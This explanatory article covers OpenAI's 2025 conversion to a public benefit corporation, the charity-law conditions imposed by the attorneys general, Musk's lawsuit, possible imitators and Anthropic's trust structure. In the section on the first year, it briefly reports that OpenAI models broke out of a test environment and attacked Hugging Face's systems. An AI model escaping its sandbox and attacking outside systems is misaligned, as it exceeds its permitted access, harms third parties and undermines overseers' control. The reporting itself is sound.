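# What OpenAI's restructuring means for future AI labs and nonprofit law

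## What charity law requires and what OpenAI's restructuring did

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity incorporated in Delaware. On 28 October 2025 it completed a restructuring that put its business into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit and the interests of those the company affects. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the company, OpenAI Group, and holds about 26% of the company's equity. The attorneys general of Delaware and of California, where the charity operates, reviewed the plan for more than a year and agreed not to object after OpenAI accepted certain conditions.

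OpenAI calls the change a recapitalization, but many of the nonprofit leaders who fought it call it a conversion, the usual term for transferring a charity's business to private owners. The two sides disagree about what a charity may do with its property.

### The rules for charitable assets

A charity has no owners. Its money, property and rights are charitable assets, which the law requires it to use for the purposes in its founding documents. The directors may sell an asset or invest the proceeds, but the proceeds remain under the same obligation. Founders and donors cannot take any surplus, and when a charity closes, its remaining assets must go to other charitable uses. Under federal tax law, an organization exempt under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code also may not let its earnings enrich insiders. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* notes that OpenAI's articles of incorporation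 rule out "the private gain of any person" and give the organization's purpose as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

A charity may still sell its business to investors if it receives fair market value, the price an informed buyer and seller would agree on if neither were under pressure to deal. If the charity accepts less, the difference is in effect a gift of charitable property to private people. The rule covers contractual rights as well as buildings and cash. A claim on future profits is an asset even if the profits never come, but that uncertainty makes it hard to value, so a charity can easily sell it for too little.

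Changing a charity's purpose is harder than selling its assets. Under the doctrine of *cy pres* (from the French for "as near as possible"), a court may redirect charitable assets to a purpose close to the original one if the original has become unlawful, impossible or impracticable. The details differ by state, and a nonprofit corporation can amend its articles more easily than a trustee can rewrite a trust. In California, though, assets that the charity gathered under its earlier purpose remain bound to that purpose after an amendment.

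State attorneys general enforce these rules, since a charity has no shareholders who could sue its directors. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity," according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general has primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts and protecting their assets, including those of out-of-state charities that do business or hold property in California. Members of the public can petition these officials but mostly cannot sue in their place. Enforcement therefore depends on the officials' resources. In *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, nonprofit law scholars Aprill and Chan Loui and a co-author warned that depleted budgets would make it hard for state and federal regulators to act effectively.

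### From charity to public benefit corporation

By 2019 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that donations would not pay for the computing power they needed. They set up a for-profit arm, managed by the charity, under an arrangement they called capped profit. Investors' returns were limited, and anything above the limit belonged to the charity. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, or $1 billion on a $10 million investment. The caps would matter only if the company became extraordinarily profitable, in which case most of the gain would go to the charity.

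In November 2023, the charity's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days. Afterwards, OpenAI began to look at structures that would weaken or end the charity's control. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October 2024, after the plans were reported. In December, OpenAI proposed that a public benefit corporation "run and control OpenAI's operations and business," while the charity would hire staff and give money to health care, education and science.

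Former employees, AI researchers and legal scholars soon wrote to the attorneys general to object, under the name Not For Private Gain. A separate group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 9 April 2025 to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. On 5 May OpenAI reversed course and said the charity would keep control of the new PBC. Delaware's officials attribute the reversal to prompting by Jennings and Bonta. In a letter to the company that day, quoted by Lawfare, a site on law and national security, Altman said the structure had changed repeatedly because the founders had known little in 2015 about how they would accomplish their mission. Ten days later, OpenAI told Bonta in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition rested on "serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus.

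In the May announcement, OpenAI conceded the point about who appoints the directors but made clear that it would still remove the profit caps, the part of the plan that investors cared about most. Negotiations over the rest lasted until the autumn. Delaware hired independent counsel and the investment bank Moelis & Company as its financial adviser. Bonta's office and OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding dated 27 October 2025, and Delaware announced a statement of no objection the next day, when the deal closed.

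Strictly speaking, a conversion happens when a charity's business or assets pass to a for-profit owner, normally in return for fair market value. Several nonprofit health insurers converted this way in the 1990s. OpenAI's charity kept its legal form and its mission, and it did not sell off its business. Its for-profit arm changed from a limited liability company to a public benefit corporation (PBC).

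Critics reply that the legal form conceals a transfer. Before the restructuring, the charity managed the business and had a claim on every dollar above the caps. Now it appoints directors who, on most questions, must weigh shareholders' interests, and the profits above the old caps belong to all shareholders in proportion to their holdings. The profit claim was plainly a charitable asset, and control arguably was too. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, quoted in the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026), also contrasts OpenAI with the insurers, whose conversions left behind separately governed foundations. She says OpenAI's charity and company remain tied together "not just at the hips but at the ankles." OpenAI has the stronger argument about the legal label. But the fair-value rule applies to a profit claim that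 a charity surrenders as much as to a hospital that it sells, so the label does not resolve the critics' complaint.

### The conditions

The conditions appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and Delaware's statement, which overlap. Under these conditions, the charity keeps control through a special class of share.

The Foundation holds Class N common stock in OpenAI Group. As long as it does, its board alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval before it changes its mission, sells material assets, merges or is wound up in a way that counts as a liquidation, issues more Class N stock or, with exceptions for one other class of share, creates stock that can vote on directors. Class N stock is separate from the 26% equity stake, so the Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares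 and still choose the company's board. It could also give up the Class N stock, and under the memorandum that decision belongs to the Foundation's own directors. The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission or an amendment that cuts back the Class N rights. The notice requirement is weaker than a veto, but it gives the state time to go to court if it thinks the directors are about to breach their duties.

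The most unusual term requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, which is the same as the charity's, on safety and security issues and to disregard stockholders' financial interests. PBC directors ordinarily balance the two. The term's effect therefore depends heavily on which decisions count as safety and security issues. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) expresses regret, for example, that the term does not expressly cover lobbying, where commercial interests and the mission could also conflict.

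The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the charity's board, oversees how OpenAI develops and releases its models. It can demand measures to reduce a risk, and it can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. A contract between the charity and the company is to give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee's exact authority depends on a September 2024 board resolution that OpenAI has not made public. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the charity's board but not the company's. He may observe all of the company's board and committee meetings.

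Everyone on the charity's board at the closing except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so the people who are supposed to supervise OpenAI Group were largely supervising themselves. As a modest remedy, the states asked that, within a year, at least one more director serve only on the charity's board. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties, taught by the company's chief compliance officer and outside counsel.

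The terms also require the company to give the charity staff time, technology and research access free of charge where the charity reasonably needs them. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the charity's board decides. The company must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, and its senior staff must be available to meet California's officials every quarter.

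Neither the memorandum nor Delaware's announcement gives a valuation. Bonta's office agreed not to object, relying on OpenAI's representation that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the charity, and Delaware said that it had sought fair financial treatment for the charity. OpenAI valued the Foundation's 26% stake at about $130 billion, which implies a value of $500 billion for the whole company. The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to obtain more shares later, which takes effect if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI described the additional equity as "significant" but did not disclose the number of shares.

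### What the charity kept and what it gave up

The table below condenses a comparison of the three structures by Not For Private Gain, a group that opposed the restructuring and still regards it as contrary to OpenAI's mission. Even so, the comparison is detailed and fairly generous to the outcome, which the group called a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan.

| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
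|---|---|---|---|
| Mission ranks above profit | Yes | No | For safety and security decisions only |
| Charity's control | Managed the business | None | Approves safety and security decisions; sole power to appoint directors, shared power to remove them |
| Oversight by attorneys general | Yes, through the charity's management role | No | Yes, over the charity's remaining powers and the agreed conditions |
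| Majority-independent board | Yes | No requirement | Yes |
| Charity governs AGI once it exists | Yes | No | No |
| Pledge to stop competing with, and assist, a safety-conscious project close to AGI | Yes | No by default | Yes, with the rest of the OpenAI Charter |
| Charity's financial stake | About 2% of equity and all profits above the caps | Roughly 9–19% of equity | 26% of equity and a warrant |
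| Philanthropy | Little | Health care, education, science | Health and disease, AI resilience |

The charity did better on nearly every point than it would have under the 2024 plan, but it lost two powers it had under the original structure: day-to-day authority over the business and the right to govern AGI. The right to govern AGI mattered in practice because Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology used to exclude AGI, and the charity could in principle have declined to commercialize it. The license no longer has that exclusion. The pledge to stand aside for a safer competitor survives only as a principle in the OpenAI Charter, the company's 2018 statement of how it would pursue its mission. Not For Private Gain notes that the pledge would have to be in the company's certificate of incorporation to be legally binding.

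Even the Foundation's power over directors is limited. Only the Foundation can appoint them, but shareholders can remove them by a two-thirds vote, up to one-third of the board in any twelve months. If votes are proportional to shares, removing a director against the Foundation's wishes would take about nine-tenths of the shares outside its 26% stake. That would be difficult today, but it becomes easier as new share issues dilute the Foundation's stake.

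The financial exchange is harder to judge, since the charity gave up a claim on extreme success for a larger share of ordinary success. As a rough calculation, suppose the charity used to receive 2% of everything up to a total cap and all of what came after, and now receives 26% throughout. If C is the cap and X is the total the company eventually pays out, the old claim was worth 0.02C + (X − C) once X passed C, and the new one is worth 0.26X. The two are equal when X is about 1.32 times C. The charity is better off now if X is below that point, in most cases by a wide margin. Above it, the old claim would have paid more, and the gap widens with every further dollar. The warrant narrows the gap by an unknown amount, and dilution would widen it. The calculation also treats many investors' separate caps as one. OpenAI has never disclosed the current caps, so people outside the negotiations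 cannot say how likely X is to pass the break-even point or check whether the charity received fair market value.

The warrant pays only if the share price rises tenfold before a deadline. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this gives the charity a reason to favor speed when its safety committee may need to order a delay.

### The first year

The Foundation's tax filing for 2025 valued its OpenAI holding at about $167 billion at the end of that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*. Of that, $140.2 billion was equity and $26.8 billion was rights to shares. The rights are presumably the warrant, whose value OpenAI had not disclosed at the closing. By September 2026, the estimated value of the equity stake had risen to nearly $200 billion. Almost all of this wealth is stock in a single private company, and the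 Foundation can spend it only by selling shares or borrowing against them.

The OpenAI Foundation's grants in 2025 came to about $41 million, nearly all of it from a single round in December. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) reported that 208 organizations received money in that round for work such as job training and AI literacy. The 2025 total is more than five times the $7.6 million in grants that OpenAI listed in the charity's tax filing for 2024, and about 0.025% of the year-end holding. In March 2026 the Foundation said it would spend at least $1 billion over the following year. It has also committed $25 billion to health and AI resilience, without a timetable.

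A private foundation of that size would have to pay out money much faster. Federal law requires private foundations, which typically get their money from one donor or family, to pay out roughly 5% of their investment assets each year. On $167 billion, that would be more than $8 billion. The rule does not apply here because the OpenAI Foundation, despite its name, is a public charity. Some commentators thought the restructuring had changed its status. Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* why it still qualifies as a public charity, but expresses concern about some of the rules that now apply to both kinds of organization.

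Evidence on the charity's supervision of the company is thinner and mixed. Kolter testified in May 2026, at the trial of a lawsuit by OpenAI's co-founder Elon Musk, that the safety committee had twice formally asked to delay a model's release and had caused other delays by requesting more information. He said the company had not pushed back. Two months later, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test weeks earlier and advised that stopping it "was not required." It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee at the time. OpenAI has since said that the committee will oversee the investigation.

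Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed the conditions one by one. It found no clear breach but marked three as potentially noncompliant: the mission-only duty, the company's support for the charity and the independence of the company's board. The last two judgments rest partly on inference, because the support agreement is secret and the company's board decides for itself which directors are independent. It also found that, as of September, the Foundation had no chief executive and no publicly known staff for overseeing the company, and OpenAI Group had not yet published its first annual report. The two directors who joined in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, sat on both boards, and both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Kolter was still the only director who served the charity alone, and a second was due by late October. By December, two of the Foundation's 11 directors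 sat outside the company's board, the minimum the states had set.

In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Orson Aguilar and Bracy (2026) wrote in July that Bonta's office had confirmed an ongoing investigation of OpenAI in reply to their public records request. Both belong to a coalition of nonprofits critical of the company. The confirmation reveals little about what the investigators suspect, if anything.

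The Class N stock would matter more if OpenAI listed on the stock market. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June, according to Fortune's *‘We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it’* (2026). In September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, saying that the company had work to do on safety and alignment first (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*), and the new window is 2027 (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). Aguilar and Bracy say that OpenAI would be the first 501(c)(3) charity to take a company it controls public, and their coalition has asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to make OpenAI explain the governance risks to investors before any sale. Shareholders would be investing in a company whose board answers to a charity and whose directors must ignore the share price whenever a decision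 concerns safety.

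## Does the outcome invite others to start as charities and convert later?

Many nonprofit leaders worry about what other founders will learn from the restructuring. One is Orson Aguilar, who runs the nonprofit LatinoProsperity and helps lead Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 organizations. He told the Chronicle of Philanthropy in January 2026 that if OpenAI succeeded "without meaningful accountability," social entrepreneurs would hear that "the nonprofit structure is just a temporary convenience." They could use it to win talent and trust, then cash out if the organization became valuable.

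### The argument step by step

A new lab set up as a charity can take tax-deductible donations, pays no tax on most of its income, and can hire researchers who would be wary of an ordinary company. OpenAI had these advantages. Elon Musk gave it $38 million, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Former employees wrote in a court brief that the charity's control of the business was "critical to OpenAI's ability to attract and retain talent," and OpenAI quoted the passage approvingly in its May 2025 letter to California's attorney general.

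Once the technology becomes valuable, the lab needs far more money than donors can give, and investors want ordinary shares in return. *Elon Musk's lawsuit could be the least of OpenAI's problems* (Hetzner, 2024) reported that by November 2024 investors valued OpenAI's for-profit arm at $157 billion, while the charity's latest tax return listed net assets of $21 million. OpenAI told California that many potential investors had declined to join its recent funding rounds because the structure offered no conventional equity. Those who did invest made their money conditional on a near-term change of structure. The charity's directors could therefore argue, with some force, that keeping the old terms would leave the mission underfunded.

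Most of the charity's wealth is its stake in the company, so an attorney general who blocks the conversion may reduce the value of the assets the office is supposed to protect. Negotiating conditions therefore looks safer than refusing. A founder who foresees this can accept strict limits at the start, when they help with recruitment and have few drawbacks, and expect to negotiate them away later.

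Founders who begin sincerely face the same pressures, so the argument does not depend on bad faith. The evidence about intentions at OpenAI is mixed. In a private note in late 2017, co-founder Greg Brockman wrote that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit," and that if they became a "b-corp" three months later, "then it was a lie." Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reported that the judge in Musk's lawsuit cited the note when she let his fraud allegations proceed. The note suggests that the commitment was weakening well before the company had a valuable product, but it was written two years after the founding, so it is poor evidence that anyone planned a conversion in 2015.

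"Cash out" also needs qualification, because nobody emptied the charity's bank account. The gain went to investors and employees, whose returns are no longer capped. They could receive it only because OpenAI had created a for-profit arm in 2019 and given them interests in it.

Other leaders the Chronicle interviewed complained instead that the OpenAI Foundation will not behave like a charity. Don Howard, who heads the James Irvine Foundation, a California grant maker, called the OpenAI Foundation's first grants "an embarrassingly small amount of money" for an organization with its resources. Catherine Bracy of the nonprofit TechEquity described it as "a glorified corporate social responsibility program," whether it spends $50 million or $50 billion. They fear that other companies will copy the arrangement, in which a very large charity is attached to a business, shares most of its directors,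 and has no duty to pay out a minimum each year.

Robert Ross, who had served on a temporary commission that advised OpenAI on its philanthropy, was more ambivalent. He saw an "epic struggle between mission and profit" inside the company. He also called it "distressing" that OpenAI had subpoenaed nonprofits, including members of Aguilar's coalition, to look for ties to Musk.

### Earlier models: health insurers and Novo Nordisk

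Ross had earlier helped lead one of the conversions that critics cite as a model. In the 1990s, California let nonprofit health insurers become for-profit companies only after they had permanently set aside their charitable assets for the public. These deals created the California Health Care Foundation, the California Wellness Foundation and the California Endowment, none of which shared its governance with the insurer that funded it. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation draws two principles from these conversions: a nonprofit's assets belong to the public rather than to founders or executives, and independent governance must protect those assets.

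OpenAI's deal kept the first principle, at least on paper, because the charity's stake remains a charitable asset that nobody may use for private ends. The deal dropped the second, because almost all the charity's directors also sit on the company's board and almost all the charity's wealth depends on the company's share price. Aguilar's coalition wants the Foundation to diversify its holdings in case AI valuations fall.

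OpenAI rejected the comparison. Its lawyers wrote that the charity was not converting, and that the state's actions against the health providers relied on a statute about nonprofits that run health facilities. They were right that the statute did not apply to OpenAI, but that does not settle whether the statute's principle of separate governance was a good one.

However, an independent foundation on the insurers' model would have money but no say over how OpenAI builds its technology. OpenAI's December 2024 plan came close to that, and the former employees and scholars who wrote to the attorneys general opposed it because it would have ended the charity's control. By contrast, the nonprofits that petitioned California in April 2025 asked the state to distribute the charitable assets to organizations "fully independent of OpenAI." Critics were thus asking for at least two different outcomes,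 and the attorneys general gave more weight to control.

Some observers prefer to compare the OpenAI Foundation with the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish charity that controls pharmaceutical companies, including the maker of widely used diabetes and weight-loss drugs. The Danish foundation uses its ownership to fund scientific research and health programs. Such foundations are more common in Europe, and this one shows that a charity can own a large business over the long term and still give away a great deal. Critics told the Chronicle that the two foundations are otherwise unlike, because the Danish one has what they regard as a fully independent board, long-established habits of transparency, and large, predictable annual grants. The comparison also doesn't help much in judging founders' incentives, because it concerns how a charity should behave once it controls a company, whereas Aguilar's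 argument concerns why someone would start a charity.

### What the charity traded

A simple calculation shows how much investors in a similar lab might gain by renegotiating. Let V be the total value the company eventually distributes, and C the total that investors could claim under their caps. If we ignore the charity's former 2% share, its old claim was V − C (never less than zero) and its new one is 0.26V. This simplification raises the break-even point slightly, to V = C/0.74, or about 1.35 times C.

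Because C is secret, the table uses an invented figure of $400 billion, which puts the break-even point at about $541 billion.

| Company value (V) | Old residual (V − C) | New stake (0.26V) | Change for the charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | $0 | $78 billion | +$78 billion |
| $500 billion | $100 billion | $130 billion | +$30 billion |
| $1 trillion | $600 billion | $260 billion | −$340 billion |
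| $2 trillion | $1.6 trillion | $520 billion | −$1.08 trillion |

The other shareholders gain whatever the charity loses. At $1 trillion they would receive $740 billion instead of $400 billion. The more confident investors are of enormous success, the more they should be willing to pay to remove the caps.

The table treats V as known, but nobody knew it when the deal closed, and uncertainty makes the old claim worth more. Suppose the company has an equal chance of being worth $100 billion or $900 billion, an average of $500 billion. The old residual would pay nothing in the bad case and $500 billion in the good one, an average of $250 billion. The 26% stake would average $130 billion. So the new stake is worth more than the old claim if the company is certain to be worth $500 billion, but much less if $500 billion is only the average of two extremes. As with financial options, a claim that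 pays only above a threshold gains value as the range of outcomes widens.

By the May 2026 trial, Musk's side was describing OpenAI as an $800 billion venture. At that value, the charity is better off with equity only if C was more than $592 billion.

The example leaves out the warrant, dilution and the value of control. The warrant is triggered only if the share price rises tenfold from closing, which would value the company at around $5 trillion if the number of shares stayed the same, so it would add nothing in any row of the table. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who criticized the deal in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, did not expect OpenAI to honor the warrant anyway. New share issues would dilute the 26% stake, but new capped investments under the old structure would also have raised C and shrunk the residual.

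Control is the hardest item to price. Robert Weissman, president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, told Hetzner in 2024 that if the charity gave up control, the public should receive 20% of the for-profit arm's value, a share then worth more than $30 billion. At the closing valuation of $500 billion, that share would be $100 billion. OpenAI owed some fraction of that sum if the charity kept only part of its control, and nothing for control if the charity kept all of it.

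### The case for the outcome

Defenders of the restructuring can point out that the charity kept its right to appoint the company's board and went from modest assets to one of the largest endowments in the world. Neither fact fits well with the idea that founders discard a charity once it has served its purpose. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor (2025), argued that the company's commercial success now pays for the mission because the charity's stake grows with the business. He had also presented control and equity together in September, in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC*, which said the stake would exceed $100 billion.

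Taylor is right that the charity's new stake can grow with the business, but this proves less than it seems to, because the charity's old claim could grow too. The new stake also provides money in ordinary cases, and sooner. That helps a charity that wants to make grants now, though a large stake also gives it a financial interest in growth that may or may not serve its purpose.

In the May 2025 letter, OpenAI made a broader argument to California. It said that rivals with no charitable mission were spending tens of billions of dollars a year, and that if it could not compete with them, a few companies and individuals might end up controlling AGI. On this view, a charity that insists on its old terms fails at its purpose even if it protects its assets. The argument is hard to dismiss, since OpenAI could not have paid for its computing power with donations. But any ambitious lab could make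 the same argument, which is partly why critics worry about imitators.

The attorneys general negotiated over governance as well as price. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman told employees the board had decided to keep the charity in control after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the two offices. In 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI: The nonprofit refuses to die*, Tyler Whitmer, an attorney at Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and a prominent critic of the 2024 plan, credited the states with winning real concessions, including a safety committee that can block a model's release. He still thought the public had lost something. A founder who hopes to repeat OpenAI's path would have to expect regulators to demand at least as much.

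### No legal precedent, but an example

A legal precedent is a court decision that later courts must follow or may rely on, and none approves OpenAI's restructuring. California's memorandum of understanding binds only the parties to it, and Delaware's statement of no objection is its attorney general's decision about this deal alone. Another attorney general, or a successor in either state, could refuse the same terms to another charity.

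Musk's lawsuit came closest to producing a ruling. In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, a federal judge in Northern California, refused to block the restructuring before trial. She wrote that Musk's own $97.4 billion bid for a controlling stake undermined his claim of irreparable harm, according to Fortune (2025). Her decision covered only whether OpenAI had to pause the restructuring during the case, and she offered Musk an early trial on his core claims.

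The trial began in April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Musk accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and accused Microsoft of helping. He asked the court to redirect as much as $150 billion to a charitable trust and to unwind the for-profit structure (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims. The verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing (The Decoder, 2026), and no one has ruled on whether OpenAI breached a charitable trust.

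Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit because the result was "creating a precedent to loot charities" (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). A week after the verdict, his lawyers were preparing the appeal and a possible second phase of the case on antitrust claims (Swift, 2026, *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*). Gonzalez Rogers suggested that the appeal would be difficult because timing was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's finding. Even if Musk wins the appeal, the likely result is another trial rather than a ruling on the merits.

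Musk, who owns a competitor, was wrong to call the outcome a precedent for looting. His lawyer Marc Toberoff made the more careful claim that the ruling could encourage startups to begin as nonprofits and add for-profit entities later to raise money and enrich their executives, as summarized in *Musk lawyer says ruling sets a ‘new formula for Silicon Valley’* (Rajan, 2026).

The dispute over timing gives Toberoff some support. Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust. He argued that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023. OpenAI replied that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up the for-profit arm in 2019. Three years from 2019 would have ended in 2022, and OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until late that year. If courts start the three-year period when a charity first sets up a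 for-profit arm, donors to a charity that changes slowly may have to sue before anyone knows whether they have a claim worth bringing. State attorneys general would then matter even more than they do now.

Legal structures can spread without court rulings, as OpenAI's 2019 structure shows. Hetzner traces it mainly to health care, where in 1998 the Internal Revenue Service began to let struggling nonprofit clinics form ventures with for-profit companies, as long as the nonprofit kept final control. OpenAI's lawyers also cited Mozilla, whose nonprofit foundation owns the company behind the Firefox browser, to show California that such arrangements were not unusual. A future lab's lawyers can cite OpenAI in the same way and start from its detailed terms. Regulators who wanted something stricter would have to explain why.

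### Whether anyone will follow

Altman predicted in March 2024 that OpenAI would not set a precedent, and said he would "heavily discourage" any startup from beginning as a nonprofit and adding a for-profit arm later. He was not a neutral judge, and OpenAI had not yet announced any plan to restructure. But Luís Calderón Gómez, a tax scholar at Yeshiva University, agreed with him later that year, arguing that there are few ways to convert without a large tax bill and a lawsuit from the government.

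Later events partly support them. The restructuring took lawyers, bankers and two attorneys general 18 months, according to *OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. For more than two years, Musk's case threatened both the restructuring and the company's plans to go public, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Faces IPO Challenges Even After Court Victory Over Musk* (2026). The case also put Brockman's private journal before a jury. A founder who mainly wants to raise money can avoid all of this by starting as a PBC, as Anthropic did.

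The deterrent has limits, though. OpenAI kept raising money throughout, and its legal costs were small relative to its $500 billion valuation. It also attracted scrutiny because it was famous and had a very rich opponent, so a lab that converts while it is small may face much less.

Two AI safety organizations have announced such a move since October 2025. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, or covertly pursuing goals of their own, said in January 2026 that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor, the charity that had housed it, to become a public benefit corporation. It said it had raised the possibility publicly since 2023 and had been open about it with the foundations that funded it. Apollo had not decided what would happen to the nonprofit entity, but it intended to spend the remaining funds on the nonprofit's mission. Apollo was discussing the move a year before OpenAI's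 plans became public, so OpenAI can hardly have inspired it. Apollo's case still shows that a lab can start with charitable money and convert later without a public fight, and that its funders can know of the possibility in advance.

The other is Luthien, whose move appears on a website that presents itself as the organization's own. The site lists the steps Apollo took "for reference," including getting an outside valuation of its intellectual property and paying the nonprofit fair market value. Luthien's charter calls for an outside "Mission Guardian" body to elect a director, but the company has put off the appointment without setting a deadline. In the meantime, its founders hold shares with seven times the normal votes, which they describe as a way to protect the mission through the early funding rounds.

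## How Anthropic's structure compares

A founder who wants a public mission can avoid charity law by never forming a charity, as Anthropic did. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021 as a for-profit company, and it is a public benefit corporation under the same Delaware statute as OpenAI Group. When it listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026, it had no charitable assets for an attorney general to protect.

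The public has no claim on Anthropic either. The company's mission depends on the PBC statute, its own charter and a trust that it designed.

### What Delaware requires of a PBC

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires a PBC to name at least one specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation, or charter. Anthropic's charter names the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

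Directors must balance that benefit against the interests of stockholders and of people the company affects, and the statute gives none of the three priority. Directors meet this duty if their decision is informed and disinterested and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." They owe no duty to the people the mission is meant to help, so a member of the public who thinks Anthropic has neglected safety cannot sue its directors on that ground.

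In an unlisted company, stockholders can sue only if they together own at least 2% of the shares. At OpenAI's closing valuation of $500 billion, that is about $10 billion of stock, so only the Foundation and very large investors could easily qualify. In a listed company, the plaintiffs need 2% or $2 million of stock, whichever is less. Anthropic's listing therefore cut its threshold from roughly $19 billion, based on its $965 billion valuation in May, to $2 million. That is about 22,500 shares at the 20 November closing price in *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

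Such a suit would still be hard to win. In July 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled in a case about MPower Financing, a student-loan PBC that had run short of cash. MPower's directors had accepted money from two lenders, whose combined stake could rise from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders argued that the directors should have sought the highest price, as directors of an ordinary company must when they sell control. The court held that this rule conflicts with a PBC's duty to balance competing interests. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) explains that the court dismissed the suit because the statute protects informed and disinterested decisions.

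The ruling helps a board equally whether it rejects a rich but reckless buyer or accepts the offer. The plaintiffs challenged only the search for better offers. They did not argue that the directors gave the public benefit too little weight, the complaint that matters most for an AI company. The court also left open whether it might review how reasonably a PBC board balances competing interests when control changes hands.

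A PBC can drop its mission more easily than it used to. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) had a section on the votes a PBC needed for certain amendments and mergers. The current version does not, so the default rule for Delaware companies applies, under which the board proposes a change to the charter and holders of a majority of the votes approve it. A company that dropped its mission this way would owe the public nothing. While it remains a PBC, it must report on its mission only every two years, and only to its stockholders.

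### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

By default, stockholders choose the directors who do the balancing. Anthropic changed that in 2023 by creating the Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, it is a purpose trust under Delaware common law, so its trustees serve a stated purpose, the same one as the company's, rather than named beneficiaries.

The trust has five seats. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trustees as independent and "financially disinterested." They choose new trustees by majority vote, after notifying the nominating and governance committee of Anthropic's board. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit.

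In October 2026 the trustees were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. The fifth seat had been empty since August, when the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Cuéllar's move shows a limit of financial disinterest, because a trustee who owns no stock may still have a future career at the company.

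The trust holds a single share of Class T stock, which has no economic rights and no vote on general shareholder matters. Its main power is to elect and remove directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) described the original plan, under which the trust would elect one of five directors, then two, then three. The board now has seven seats, and the trust has had the right to fill four of them since February 2026, under a charter that Anthropic filed with its amended registration statement of 2 November. Trustees also advise the board and executives but have no authority over strategy or daily management (Popular AI, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, 2026).

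For much of 2026, the trust lacked the board majority it was entitled to choose. A director resigned in May, and the trust had not filled the seat by early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders, with the chief executive able to break most ties.

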